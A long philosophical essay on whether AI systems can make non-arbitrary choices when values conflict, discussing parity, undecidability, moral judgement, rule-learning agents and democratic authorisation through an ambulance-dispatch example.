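A machine that has correctly identified a hard choice could toss a coin or follow one of its models, but neither would resolve the choice in Wang's sense. To resolve it, the machine would have to form a preference it did not have, through deliberation that changed its own aims. Sartre's student could do this, and would become a somewhat different person by doing so. Wang calls the machine's inability to do this the Resolution Problem. Some systems already adjust their own reward models, but under learning rules that people designed for people's purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion here and does not claim that the problem is permanent.

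One might object that people's aims also come from outside, through upbringing and culture. Wang answers that people do not usually revise their aims under someone else's authority or for someone else's purposes. But a hiring committee does something close to that, because its firm set its task, and Chang still thinks it can commit on the firm's behalf.

Laitinen and Sahlgren attribute the difference between people and machines to what they call normative powers. A person can create a duty by making a promise or signing a contract, because others recognise her authority to do so. They argue that a robot has no will to exercise and no autonomy that others must respect, so the option it selects gives nobody a new reason to act.

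They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. A designer could program a robot always to prefer one of two options that are on a par, but then the robot would not recognise the choice as hard. The designer may also lack the standing to decide. Nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting, and someone who builds a faulty voting machine exercises power over an election without the voters' right to decide it. A user has a better claim to decide, but she would have to do so when the choice arises, perhaps by taking a call from a delivery robot that has stopped in the street.

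Wang thinks the main reason to build machines that resolve hard choices, if engineers ever can, would be cases in which a machine can neither wait for a person nor properly pick at random. Such machines might also reduce the harms of the Identification Problem, and he links them to accountability, as he did in his objection to randomising. One reason against building them is that a machine that can revise its aims may do so in ways people do not want. The line between limited revision and full autonomy may also be hard to draw, and changing aims are harder to track and explain. Finally, people may be entitled to keep some decisions about values for themselves. Wang gives no verdict, but the last reason seems strong for ambulances, where the software's new priorities would decide which residents wait.

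### Whether hard choices are vague or merely uncertain

John Broome, who defended lotteries between equal claims, explains hard choices by vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren illustrate his view by comparing Stonehenge with a line of churches, ordered from most to least impressive. The churches at the top are more impressive than Stonehenge and those at the bottom are less so. The churches in between form a zone where it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive. Slightly improving a church in the middle of this zone would usually leave it in the zone. Vagueness therefore predicts the same result in the small-improvement test as parity does.

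Chang replies that people may settle vague cases by stipulation. If a vehicle in a photograph is a borderline bus, they can decide whether to call it a bus, even by tossing a coin. But it would be wrong to decide whether a child goes into foster care by tossing a coin between two definitions of her best interests. Chang concludes that the foster-care decision is hard for some reason other than vagueness.

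But the two cases also differ in what is at stake. Suppose surgeons may remove a patient's organs only if he is dead, and the concept of death leaves open whether he is. Tossing a coin to decide would seem monstrous, even though the difficulty comes from vagueness. Conversely, Wang allows a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona, which he treats as incommensurable. Whether a coin toss is acceptable may therefore depend partly on what is at stake and for whom. This counts against the position in Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, which follows Chang in holding that what people may delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how high the stakes are.

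The other rival explanation is that one option is better but nobody knows which. Chang asks us to imagine a god who can see someone's whole future as a tax accountant and her whole future as a lumberjack. Chang thinks even the god might find that neither life is better, and that slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. But someone who thinks hard choices are hard only because of ignorance will reply that the god would know which life was better. The example illustrates Chang's view but gives that person no new reason to accept it.

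These explanations call for different responses, but a split among scoring models doesn't show which explanation is right. Reporting the split to a person is sensible under any of them if there is time. Chang suggests that the mathematics of her project could be useful even if her account of hard choices is wrong.

### Commitment and picking with conviction

According to Chang, people may have reasons to commit to one option over another, but those reasons cannot guide the commitment. If so, one could object that committing is just picking with conviction. A student who picked philosophy at random and then threw herself into it might study as hard, and reject law firms as firmly, as one who committed to it.

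Chang would answer that the two students have different reasons afterwards. In her example, a woman finds Tom, Dick and Harry on a par as partners. If she commits to Harry, he may become the best partner for her, and she has less reason to respond to Tom's flirting. If she only drifts into a life with Harry, Tom is still on a par with him. This difference is real, but it begins after the commitment, and nothing favoured Harry before then. Her new reason also lasts only as long as she keeps willing it, since she can withdraw her commitment at any time.

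So even if Chang is right, the new option-level reason cannot explain why the woman committed to Harry. A procedure-level reason supports the commitment at that point, namely that it is her life and she is the right person to decide how it goes. Sartre's student can say the same, but a dispatcher who commits to the queue is deciding about other people's lives. If he tells Bell that the service stands for first come, first served, Bell can ask why it does not stand for treating the sicker caller first. By hypothesis, nothing made the queue the better choice before the dispatcher committed to it, and a random draw would at least have given Bell a chance.

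Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adapt the theory to choices that affect many people. They treat a commitment as a pledge from developers to a system's stakeholders about how the system is meant to operate. This is closer to a promise than to Chang's inner act of will. Bell can hold the developers to it, but its authority would depend on how they reached it and whom they consulted.

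Chang's tolerance of drifting creates another difficulty, because if a committee may rationally drift towards Arun, it is not obvious why software may not simply choose him. When the interviewer for Cherwell suggested that machines would still do well in easy cases, Chang compared them to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each choice may be good, but the child gives up part of her agency. The comparison is persuasive for careers but weaker for ambulances, because neither Ito nor Bell would be shaping a life by making the decision.

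*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) gives a reason for having humans decide that fits emergencies better. When a person's life or liberty is at stake, it argues, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree that the machine's decision is right. Because this reason doesn't depend on parity, it would also require a person in many easy cases, which makes it more demanding than Chang's view.

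### Choices too fast to hand over

Wang's main practical objection to handing hard choices over to a person is that there is sometimes no time to do so. A car may face many such choices on a single journey, such as whether to give a cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Handing each of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and create serious hazards. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds. A driver who looked up at the last moment would only have time to react, not to commit to a choice. Wang expects the same problem in automated trading, healthcare and war.

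Chang accepts that her design will be too slow for some uses, and suggests that this may be an advantage, because AI is less suitable for fields full of hard choices. This is plausible for prison sentences and foster care, where a more careful decision may be worth a few days' delay. It is less plausible for driving. If automated cars killed fewer people than human drivers, giving them up because they cannot wait for a person's commitment would lead to more deaths.

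People could instead commit in advance, by deciding before any journey how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth. Laitinen and Sahlgren would object that hard choices are particular choices that arise in the course of life, so nobody can settle them all beforehand. But in Chang's own hiring example, one commitment can settle later cases, since the committee does not meet again to choose between Charlie and Delicia. An advance commitment can work the same way for cases like the ones people anticipated. A car will sometimes meet a case nobody anticipated and will then need some other rule.

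A dispatch service has slightly more time to decide than a car does. The agent could alert a human dispatcher whenever its models disagree, and follow a default, such as queue order or a random draw, if nobody answers within a few seconds. A committee could review these calls every month and commit the town to a priority for similar cases. Until it did, the agent would often use the default for callers like Ito and Bell, so the town would need a good reason for choosing it.

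## The view that machines cannot decide for reasons

Suppose the town makes a fair draw the default. The agent's models disagree, no dispatcher answers, and the agent draws a number and sends the ambulance to Ito. Chang would say that a machine cannot commit to one of two options on a par, but her view allows it to act well when one option is better. A stronger sceptic thinks that a machine never chooses for a reason. On this view, it calculates when its instructions yield an answer, and otherwise chance or an accident of design determines the result. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in 1992 that what machines do must be "either arbitrary or strictly rulelike".

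People argue for this view in four ways, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others. They appeal to what deciding is, what computers can compute, what moral judgement involves, or where a machine gets its moral views.

### Deciding what calculation leaves open

In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster (1991) said that we can decide only those questions that are in principle undecidable. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two is decidable, because anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic must give the same answer, and so there is nothing left for a person to decide. How the universe began is undecidable, he thought, because nobody was there to watch. He considered choice, not chance, the complement of necessity, so when nothing compels us to give a particular answer, we are free to choose one and responsible for what we choose.

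Von Foerster was talking about people, but his claim is easy to turn against machines. Which caller rang first is a decidable question, and the dispatch agent can answer it from its clock. The town's rules do not settle whether a caller's place in the queue matters more than severity, so a person who answered that question would be deciding. The agent would answer it with a weight that somebody typed in or with a random number, so its answer would come from necessity or chance rather than from a decision.

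Jacques Derrida made a related claim about judges in "Force of Law", a 1989 lecture. He would not call a judge just, free or responsible for only applying a rule, as a calculating machine does, even if the ruling is lawful. He would not use those words for a judge who ignores the law and improvises, either. In a real decision, the law binds the judge, but he must still judge afresh how it applies to the case. Derrida called this the ordeal of the undecidable. His standard is stricter than von Foerster's, because it excludes a free choice that takes no account of Ito's wait or Bell's symptoms.

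Both claims, when used against machines, confuse two kinds of openness. A question is open if no rule or argument settles its answer, while a process is open if no cause settles its outcome. Someone who knew enough about a dispatcher's brain might predict that she will favour the queue, but whether she should favour it would still be open. A program's code may guarantee that it selects Bell even though nothing in the town's rules implies that it should. If having causes rules out deciding, people probably don't decide either. If it doesn't, the sceptic needs some other difference between the dispatcher and the program.

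Von Foerster gives no standard for recognizing a choice, apart from the responsibility that he thinks comes with it. He also doesn't explain why choosing an answer to an undecidable question is better than making an arbitrary pick, a difficulty that Chang's theory of commitment shares. Derrida's standard is no easier to apply, since he held that nobody can be certain that a decision in his sense has taken place.

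Sweeting (2022), in *Undeciding the decidable*, criticises von Foerster for a different reason. He argues that an ethics of personal choice is of limited help where there is conflict or inequality or where people have to act together. Many injustices lie in questions that a framework has already settled, and he wants people to reopen, or "undecide", those questions. An agent can calculate which caller scores higher on the severity scale, but somebody chose the scale, and it may underrate symptoms that are common in one part of town. If Sweeting is right, people are responsible for the agent's routine calculations as well as for what it does when the rules give no answer. A program could help by finding that callers with certain symptoms die more often than their scores predict, but someone would still have to decide to change the scale.

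### Programs that may never stop

The second argument for scepticism starts from a theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Some programs finish and others run for ever, often because of a mistake. The theorem shows that no checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

Suppose a programmer had the checker. She could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to see whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the checker reports that the program would finish, Contrary loops forever. If the checker reports that it would not, Contrary stops. Now suppose she gives Contrary its own text. If Contrary finishes, the checker must have reported that it would finish, which makes Contrary loop forever. If Contrary loops forever, the checker must have reported that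 it would not finish, which makes Contrary stop. Both cases are contradictory, so the checker cannot exist. Running a program and waiting is no substitute, because a program that has not finished after a year might still finish later.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this to machines that learn moral principles from examples. He holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in time in every situation, and that an agent that merely lets an earlier decision run its course is not acting morally. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets (aircraft first), minimising collateral damage, and respecting international law. The drone has already locked on to an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields, and it starts to recalculate. If the calculation never ends, the strike goes ahead, because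 that was the last action the drone settled on. No checking machine can establish in every case whether the drone will finish, so nobody can guarantee that it will decide.

The theorem is too weak to support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. For example, a program that scores two options against three commitments and takes the higher total will always stop. Passamonti replies that nobody can understand principles that a machine has learned from data. But engineers can know how many steps a neural network will take to give an answer without knowing why it gives that answer, because a typical network carries out a fixed series of multiplications and additions for each output.

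A time limit removes the problem even for programs that might run forever. Suppose the drone is twenty seconds from its target, and its engineers have programmed it to abort if the calculation takes more than ten seconds. It will then act on the result or abort in time, even if the calculation would never have ended. The danger in Passamonti's case came from the default action, which was to strike. There is a good procedure-level reason to make aborting the default, since a commander can order another strike tomorrow if the first was wrongly aborted, while civilian deaths are irreversible.

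Passamonti could reply that a drone that turns away because a timer ran out has not decided anything about these civilians. That seems right, and it is the part of his argument worth keeping. The engineers decided when they chose what the drone should do if it ran out of time. But this point does not depend on the halting problem, since it would also be true of a drone whose calculations always finished within a minute. Calculations that finish too late are a more realistic worry than calculations that never finish. Stenseke's thesis on moral machines includes an analysis of how computing resources enable and constrain ethical decisions.

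Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, if necessary with the help of a higher-ranking officer nearby. But people sometimes freeze or run out of time, and engineers could give the drone a similar fallback to the officer. No person can guarantee a decision in all circumstances, so if moral agency required such a guarantee, there would be no moral agents.

### A right answer that no program always finds

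Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, use the same theorem more carefully. They build a series of trolley cases, and no one could solve the early ones. In one, you shoot a villain who is trying to turn a switch to send a trolley towards some workers, but you don't know that the switch has rusted and will not move. In the last case, the villain has apparently repented and has written the software for a new automatic switch. A robot holding her has the complete source code and must decide whether to let her go. It should release her if the software would never send a train onto a track that is closed for repairs, and keep her in custody if some sequence of signals would make the software do so.

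This case has one right answer, all the information is available, and nothing happens by chance. Yet no program can give the right answer for every piece of software she might have written. Take any program P, and suppose we want to know whether it ever finishes. We can write switch software that responds to a signal n characters long by running P for n steps, and sends the train onto the closed track only if P has finished by then. This software always responds quickly, and it is dangerous for some signal exactly when P eventually finishes. A robot that could always tell dangerous software from safe software could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which no program can do.

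A time limit helps much less here, because it makes the robot act without ensuring that it acts rightly. Englert and colleagues deliberately let the robot take as long as it likes, and point out that a deadline would only make its task harder. If it must release her after a day unless it has found a fault, it will free some saboteurs. If it must keep her unless it has proved the software safe, it will imprison some innocent engineers.

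The result concerns the worst case, however. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases a robot gets wrong might be rare or contrived, and that it is hard even to define "most" among infinitely many programs. They also recommend a way of changing the task: manufacturers should have to supply a proof, which a computer can check, that their software meets its specification. Checking a written proof always comes to an end. A railway that installed only proven software would turn away some harmless programs, but it would protect its workers. (The robot would still not know what to do with an engineer who had no proof.)

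Englert and colleagues expressly do not address whether a human guard would do better. A guard who reads the code by hand has no known method that works for every program. If a computer could in principle carry out all of her reasoning, the theorem applies to her too. If not, the sceptic has to explain what ability she has that a computer lacks, and that explanation cannot come from the theorem. In any case, someone who gets the answer wrong has still made a decision, like a judge who convicts an innocent person.

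Von Foerster used "undecidable" in a different sense from the theorem's, so the theorem does not support him. In computer science, a class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly, even though each has a definite answer. P either finishes or doesn't, whatever anyone chooses to say. Von Foerster called a single question undecidable if no framework settles it, which leaves people free to choose an answer. The choice between Ito and Bell may be undecidable in his sense. If so, a more powerful computer would not help, for reasons unrelated to endless loops.

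### Judgement that rules cannot capture

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). The first is that morality is not codifiable. By their definition, which Gudmunsen quotes, morality is codifiable if universal rules could capture the true moral theory and a morally uneducated person could apply those rules competently in any situation. Many moral theories imply that morality does not meet this definition. Moral particularism, for instance, holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Acting well then takes judgement, and Purves and his co-authors argue that machines lack every ability that might constitute judgement, such as moral imagination. They admit that this objection fails if morality is codifiable.

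But even if morality is uncodifiable, a computer might still be able to handle it. Rules that an uneducated person could apply have to be fairly short and in ordinary words, whereas a neural network's behaviour is determined by billions of numbers that nobody could follow as moral rules. Networks have learned from examples to tell cats from dogs, although nobody has written down rules by which a person could do so in every case. The definition of uncodifiability leaves open whether machines could learn moral judgement in the same way.

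*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) offers a reason for doubt that applies to machines that learn. In many subjects, truths support one another, so we can work out a missing one from the rest. For example, if a three-by-three grid contains a single x, and we know that the x is in the middle row but not at its right-hand end, we can infer that it is not in the right-hand column, even if nobody recorded that fact. A language model could use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar hope in 2024 when he said that true things are connected in a web into which lies do not fit.

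Queloz doubts that moral truths form a web of this kind. He draws on value pluralism, the view that distinct values, such as justice and mercy, can conflict and have no common measure. Two contradictory beliefs about geography cannot both be true, but it can be true both that honesty requires someone to speak and that kindness requires her to keep quiet. Whichever value she overrides can still give her cause to feel regret or make amends. A model that removed contradictions from its moral data, as it should with geography, would therefore misrepresent morality. Even if the dispatch agent had seen thousands of cases in which severity competed with distance, it could not safely infer how severity compares with ten minutes on the floor.

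Some developers have tried to preserve conflicts between values. The model Kaleido learned from about 218,000 values, rights and duties that the language model GPT-4 had generated for 31,000 situations. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido produces a hundred considerations, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. Queloz thinks such a list could remind people of things they had overlooked. But the relevance score measures how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in that kind of situation, not how much the value matters in the case at hand. He argues that each agent has to judge that for herself, because even someone with an excellent adviser still has to decide whether to follow the advice.

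Queloz claims only that moral gaps are harder for a model to fill, and only if pluralism is true. He also thinks people can have good reasons to put one value first in a particular case, even without a common measure. Those reasons might produce patterns in human decisions that a model could learn, although the patterns would be less tidy than those in geography. He is right that a machine adviser cannot make its user's decision for her. But a dispatch agent acts without consulting anyone, and his point leaves open whether such a machine can make a decision of its own. Queloz also wants some decisions, such as a choice of career, to be true to the person who makes them. That requirement, like Chang's commitments, matters less when the decision is about other people's lives.

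The second objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine that always did what a good person would do. They argue that it would not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of a group he hates, but who kills only legitimate targets. Something seems wrong with sending him to fight, even though he acts as a good soldier would. They think a machine also lacks good motives, even though it feels no hatred.

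The racist soldier is disturbing partly because he might do something terrible when nobody is looking. If we could be certain that he never would, we would object mainly to his character. This matters for arbitrariness because the reasons that support an act can differ from the reasons that move the agent. If Bell is in much greater danger than Ito, that fact supports sending the ambulance to Bell, whatever moves the sender. The town could cite it if Ito complained, even if the sceptic is right that the agent never acts on reasons. So a machine's choices could be non-arbitrary even if it cannot decide for reasons. People would have to defend those choices, and they could do so only where there are reasons that support them.

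### Borrowed judgement

Gudmunsen answers the uncodifiability objection with an imaginary device called the Moral Decision Machine. Its designers collect hundreds of years of human moral decisions in a database. Each entry records what someone did and the physical facts of the situation, including the people's roles and relationships. When the machine faces a new situation, it gathers the same kinds of facts, finds an entry that matches in every relevant respect, and does exactly what that person did. In a hostage negotiation, it would speak and act as some past negotiator did, searching again whenever the situation changed.

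The machine contains no moral principles, yet it would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do. Gudmunsen assumes that moral reasons depend on the physical facts. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the machine would have found another entry and acted differently. It might be erratic, since it could go from a cautious negotiator's opening to an entry in which an aggressive one stormed the building. It would also repeat people's mistakes, but Gudmunsen points out that we don't conclude from those mistakes that people are blind to moral reasons.

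The device is less convincing where no rule settles the case. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant before the machine can match anything, and that is partly a moral question. Whether ten minutes of waiting counts as relevant, for example, determines which entries match the call from Ito. Even if the relevant facts are agreed, the database might contain two equally good matches, one in which a dispatcher chose the earlier caller and one in which a dispatcher chose the sicker one. Both dispatchers may have had reasons, but the machine has no reason to copy one rather than the other.

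Gudmunsen does not think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent. It depends entirely on people's moral judgement, so it cannot be responsible for what it does, and he thinks the same is true of many artificial systems. He does not regard this as a permanent barrier, and suggests that artificial agents might develop values of their own if they evolved instead of following a design.

People also take most of their moral views from others. A new dispatcher, for example, follows the protocol before she understands it. Unlike the machine, she can later find faults in the protocol and explain them. This suggests that depending on others is a matter of degree, and that it becomes a serious defect when an agent cannot examine the views it has adopted. It also suggests that a designer would have to give the machine some way to store the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

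### An agent built to act on reasons

According to functionalism, whether a system responds to reasons depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. Gudmunsen accepts a version of this view. On this view, it is enough that a fact reliably leads the system to act as that fact warrants, through a process that weighs it against other considerations. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe an agent designed along these lines, though they had not yet tested it.

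The agent lives in a small grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. It earns reward for carrying a package from the north shore to the south as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, and they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

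Its moral knowledge consists of default rules, in a logic devised by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a fact to a kind of action that the fact favours, and it holds unless a higher-ranking rule defeats it. The agent needs two:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

At each step, the agent identifies the morally relevant facts and the rules they trigger. It then checks whether any single move would comply with all of those rules. If so, it must comply with them all. If not, a higher-ranking rule defeats a lower-ranking one. The agent blocks every move that conflicts with the remaining rules and chooses among the others by expected reward. Because it considers reward only after applying the rules, it never trades a life for a faster delivery.

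The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the way. If rescuing ranks above waiting, the agent goes to the rescue. If the agent has not yet learned a ranking, each rule forms a consistent set on its own, and the agent selects one of the two sets at random. When it selects waiting, it blocks the move towards the bridge and stays on the shore.

A "moral judge", who may be a person or another program, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. The agent adds this rule if it lacks it and ranks it above the rule it acted on. From then on, it goes to the rescue whenever the two rules conflict. The agent starts with no rules, so it learns both the rules and their ranking from such corrections.

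The agent's choice to wait was arbitrary as well as random. The agent had a consideration in favour of waiting, but no option-level reason to prefer waiting to a rescue. Baum and colleagues give no procedure-level reason for using chance either. They could perhaps have said that using chance gives both people some protection.

The agent also does not need to choose at random to learn, and doing so may delay learning. The judge intervenes only when the agent has done wrong, so if the agent happens to choose the rescue, its rules remain unranked. With even odds, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will still have no ranking after three such dilemmas. It can learn the ranking from this judge only by first failing to rescue somebody, which is tolerable in a simulation but not on a real river.

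After the correction, the agent no longer chooses at random. It can cite a reason, which is that someone was drowning and rescuing ranks above waiting. But it already had the rule linking drowning to rescue, so it learned only the ranking, and the judge gave no reason for that. If the judge had said that the agent should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the agent would have learned the opposite ranking just as readily. The correction therefore turns an arbitrary choice into a reasoned one only if the judge had a good reason for the ranking. There may well be one here, since the drowning person will die without help, while the agent could perhaps pull out a person it had pushed in. But the agent doesn't learn that reason from the correction.

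Baum and colleagues partly allow for this. They call an action internally justified if the agent's own reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. Their agent's actions are internally justified whenever it follows its own rules, but externally justified only if its feedback was sound. Yet they first set aside the question of what is right in the dilemma, then use a judge that treats waiting as a violation. For their first version, they plan to use a judge that follows rules written by hand, so the agent would learn what its designers already believed.

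The method would also need refining before a town could use it. If the judge tells the dispatch agent that it should have gone to Bell because he was sicker, the agent will rank severity above the queue in every case, even when one caller is barely sicker and the other has waited an hour. If the judge later objects that the agent should have gone to the earlier caller, each rule will have to outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. The judge could avoid this contradiction by citing a narrower fact, such as that the caller had waited more than an hour. The agent would then add a new rule and rank it above severity. After many such corrections, its exceptions would resemble case law.

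An agent of this kind still has two advantages over the Moral Decision Machine. It records which fact mattered, so it can apply the lesson to situations that look quite different from the original. Ito or an auditor could also read and dispute its ranking, which would be much harder with the settings of a neural network.

When a person learns to put drowning first, something in her brain also changes and leads her to act differently, so a sceptic who insists that this is still only calculation must explain what the machine lacks. The most plausible answer is that she can ask the judge why, compare his answer with other cases, and refuse the correction if it makes no sense, whereas the agent changes its ranking whenever he objects. This difference is real, but none of the four arguments shows that every machine must have this limitation. Language models already produce objections and arguments,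 although it takes tests to find out whether those arguments affect what the models do. Until a machine can challenge its corrections, its reasons will be only as good as those of the people who correct it. The choice of judge for the dispatch agent is therefore as important as the design of the rules, and Ito and Bell may want a say in that choice.

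## The view that people must authorise how the gaps are filled

Suppose the residents vote, before the dispatch agent takes its first call, that the earlier caller goes first unless a later one is much sicker. Bell calls after Ito and is only slightly sicker, so the ambulance goes to Ito. If Bell asks why, the town can tell him, without having to prove that Ito's claim was stronger, that he had the same vote as everyone else on how to settle such cases and that he can campaign to change the rule.

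On this view, a machine's choice is not arbitrary if the people it affects, or a body that answers to them, have approved the way it chooses. Their approval is a procedure-level reason based on legitimacy. A rule is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to make it, which gives even those who think it mistaken some reason to accept its results. Someone who thinks a local tax unwise still has reason to pay it if an elected council set it. The machine's choice can therefore be non-arbitrary even if the machine hasn't discovered the moral truth and the residents disagree about it. The view also explains why it was troubling for a lone dispatcher to commit the service to the queue, since nobody gave him the right to decide that for the town.

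### Three responses to moral disagreement

Residents may vote differently because they disagree about what is right, not just because they want different things. Robinson (2023) argues in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that moral disagreement is unusually hard to handle. She imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways, and asks what it should do when those people disagree. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, the system should treat each friend's belief as evidence. If one wants to ski on a shared holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, so the system should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement might call for either response, or for applying a moral theory regardless of what the people concerned think.

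Suppose 52 of 100 residents hold the queue view and 48 hold the harm view. Builders convinced of the harm view could program it in, and the ambulance would go to Bell. Robinson finds hardly anyone who recommends this, because the choice of theory is itself in dispute. More plausible moral solutions rely on principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or would accept under fair conditions. DeepMind (2020) suggested modelling fair conditions with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or which moral view they will hold.

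Neither search for agreement does much to settle whether Ito or Bell should get the ambulance first. Everyone in town may accept that nobody should die while an ambulance stands idle, but that principle does not rank the two callers. Behind the veil of ignorance, residents might choose the severity rule because any of them could be the sicker caller, or the queue because any of them could lose their place to someone who exaggerates. Robinson therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step that can narrow a disagreement but often won't end it.

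A compromise solution starts from the residents' conflicting views, much as the moral parliament started from conflicting theories within one agent. Under a simple majority vote, the ambulance goes to Ito by 52 to 48. A rule that gives something to both sides, such as the one that follows the queue unless the difference in severity is large, also favours her.

An epistemic solution treats the same survey as evidence of which view is true. If the agent uses the survey shares as its credences and keeps the earlier scores, going to Ito is worth 0.52 × 10 = 5.2 and going to Bell is worth 0.48 × 12 = 5.76. The agent therefore sends the ambulance to Bell, although most residents favour the queue.

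The two methods also treat individual residents differently. Thirty supporters of the queue who took their opinion from the same newspaper column still have thirty votes, but their opinions may provide little more evidence than the column alone. A resident who has thought about triage for years has only one vote, but her opinion may be better evidence than most. Robinson adds that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a poll may produce only a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics.

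Robinson compares the three responses by how acceptable and predictable their decisions would be to people, how safe they are, and how close they are likely to come to the moral truth. She concludes that moral solutions are the weakest, but finds neither compromise nor evidence clearly better than the other. Both can give everyone an equal say and tie the system to people's actual views, which may keep it from doing something that nearly everyone abhors.

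Residents can also disagree about which method to use. The agent could treat that disagreement as evidence that it should hold a vote, but it would then have started with an epistemic method. However many layers of methods for choosing methods they add, the builders have to choose a starting point without complete agreement or certainty. Robinson advises choosing the one with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely it is to get things morally wrong and how much would be lost. Which method is least risky varies with the information available. A compromise that infers people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases may be much riskier than an epistemic method that consults moral philosophers, but better data could reverse the comparison.

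This is sensible advice, but it does not give the builders a neutral way to decide. To judge what the town would lose by ignoring the vote, they need to know how bad it is to overrule people about their own ambulance service. Someone who favours the vote and someone who favours the evidence will probably disagree about that. Robinson acknowledges that she leaves open how to identify and weigh such risks.

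People's approval may matter even if there are moral facts, as Robinson assumes. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that people must still choose which ethical concepts to live by even if such facts exist. In the ambulance case, suppose one town calls a service fair if it takes people in turn, and another calls it fair if it puts greater need first. Both can be right about the facts, since going to Ito is fair in one sense and going to Bell is fair in the other. Those facts do not determine which kind of fairness a third town should organise its service around. The town could ask which kind it *ought* to use, but people might also have rival concepts of "ought", and the same question would arise about those.

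A moral realist can reply that one concept of "ought" has an authority that its rivals lack, and that a community using a different one is mistaken. Even if that reply fails, the argument shows only that people have a choice to make, not that they should make it by voting or that whatever they choose is acceptable.

### What a vote leaves undecided

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that asking the residents only moves the builders' own moral choices elsewhere, where they are often hidden, instead of removing them. They distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against each option, from social aggregation, which combines the judgements or preferences of different people.

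Their example of moral aggregation is a platform that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it follows a norm about protecting children. Leaving it up keeps a public-domain picture available and preserves a historical record. If the software counts favourable considerations, leaving the picture up scores two and removing it scores one. A rule that requires a score of at least two would permit only leaving it up, while a rule that any unfavourable consideration rules out an option could forbid both. The software needs a rule of this kind, and the facts about the photograph do not determine which one.

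If the platform polls its users instead, it has to decide whose opinions count, how to collect them and how to combine them. The town faces the same questions. Bell might be visiting from elsewhere and have no vote, although the decision affects him more than it affects almost any voter. The method of counting votes matters just as much. Suppose the town offers three policies for close calls: follow the queue, follow severity, or hold a fair draw.

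| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Queue | Draw | Severity |
| 35 | Severity | Draw | Queue |
| 25 | Draw | Severity | Queue |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the town adopts the queue and the ambulance goes to Ito. If the town drops the least popular first choice and holds a run-off, the draw's supporters switch to severity, which wins by 60 to 40, and the ambulance goes to Bell. If the town compares the policies in pairs, the draw beats the queue by 60 to 40 and severity by 65 to 35, so Ito and Bell get equal chances. The residents' preferences are the same under all three methods. Arrow's theorem, which limited the ways of combining theories inside one agent, also rules out any method of counting votes that would satisfy everybody's reasonable demands.

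Some matters may not belong in a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed in 1970 that individuals should have the final say over certain issues. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block it, whatever other users think. In the dispatch case, Ito could have the right to give up her place to Bell even if the town had voted for the queue. But Sen also proved that such rights can conflict with other conditions people want a collective choice to meet, so the town needs a reason for each right it grants.

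Authorisation is less arbitrary than the weights it is meant to replace, even though somebody has to pick the method of counting. A town usually has a council with established voting rules before it buys any software, and residents can contest those rules through the same institutions. The builders of an agent have no comparable standing when they choose an exchange rate between theories. An existing rule can still be a poor one, and its age is only a modest reason to keep it. Baum and Slavkovik ask for procedures that have explicit assumptions and can be challenged and revised. Bell could then see that a different method of counting would have sent him the ambulance, and argue for that method next time.

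### Acting for one user or for everyone

Approval also depends on whom the machine acts for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A machine that cannot be morally responsible acts on people's behalf. Those people might be the individual users who would otherwise have made each choice, or the designers and regulators who control many copies at once. Thoma shows that the two groups can have good reason to want different behaviour from the same machine.

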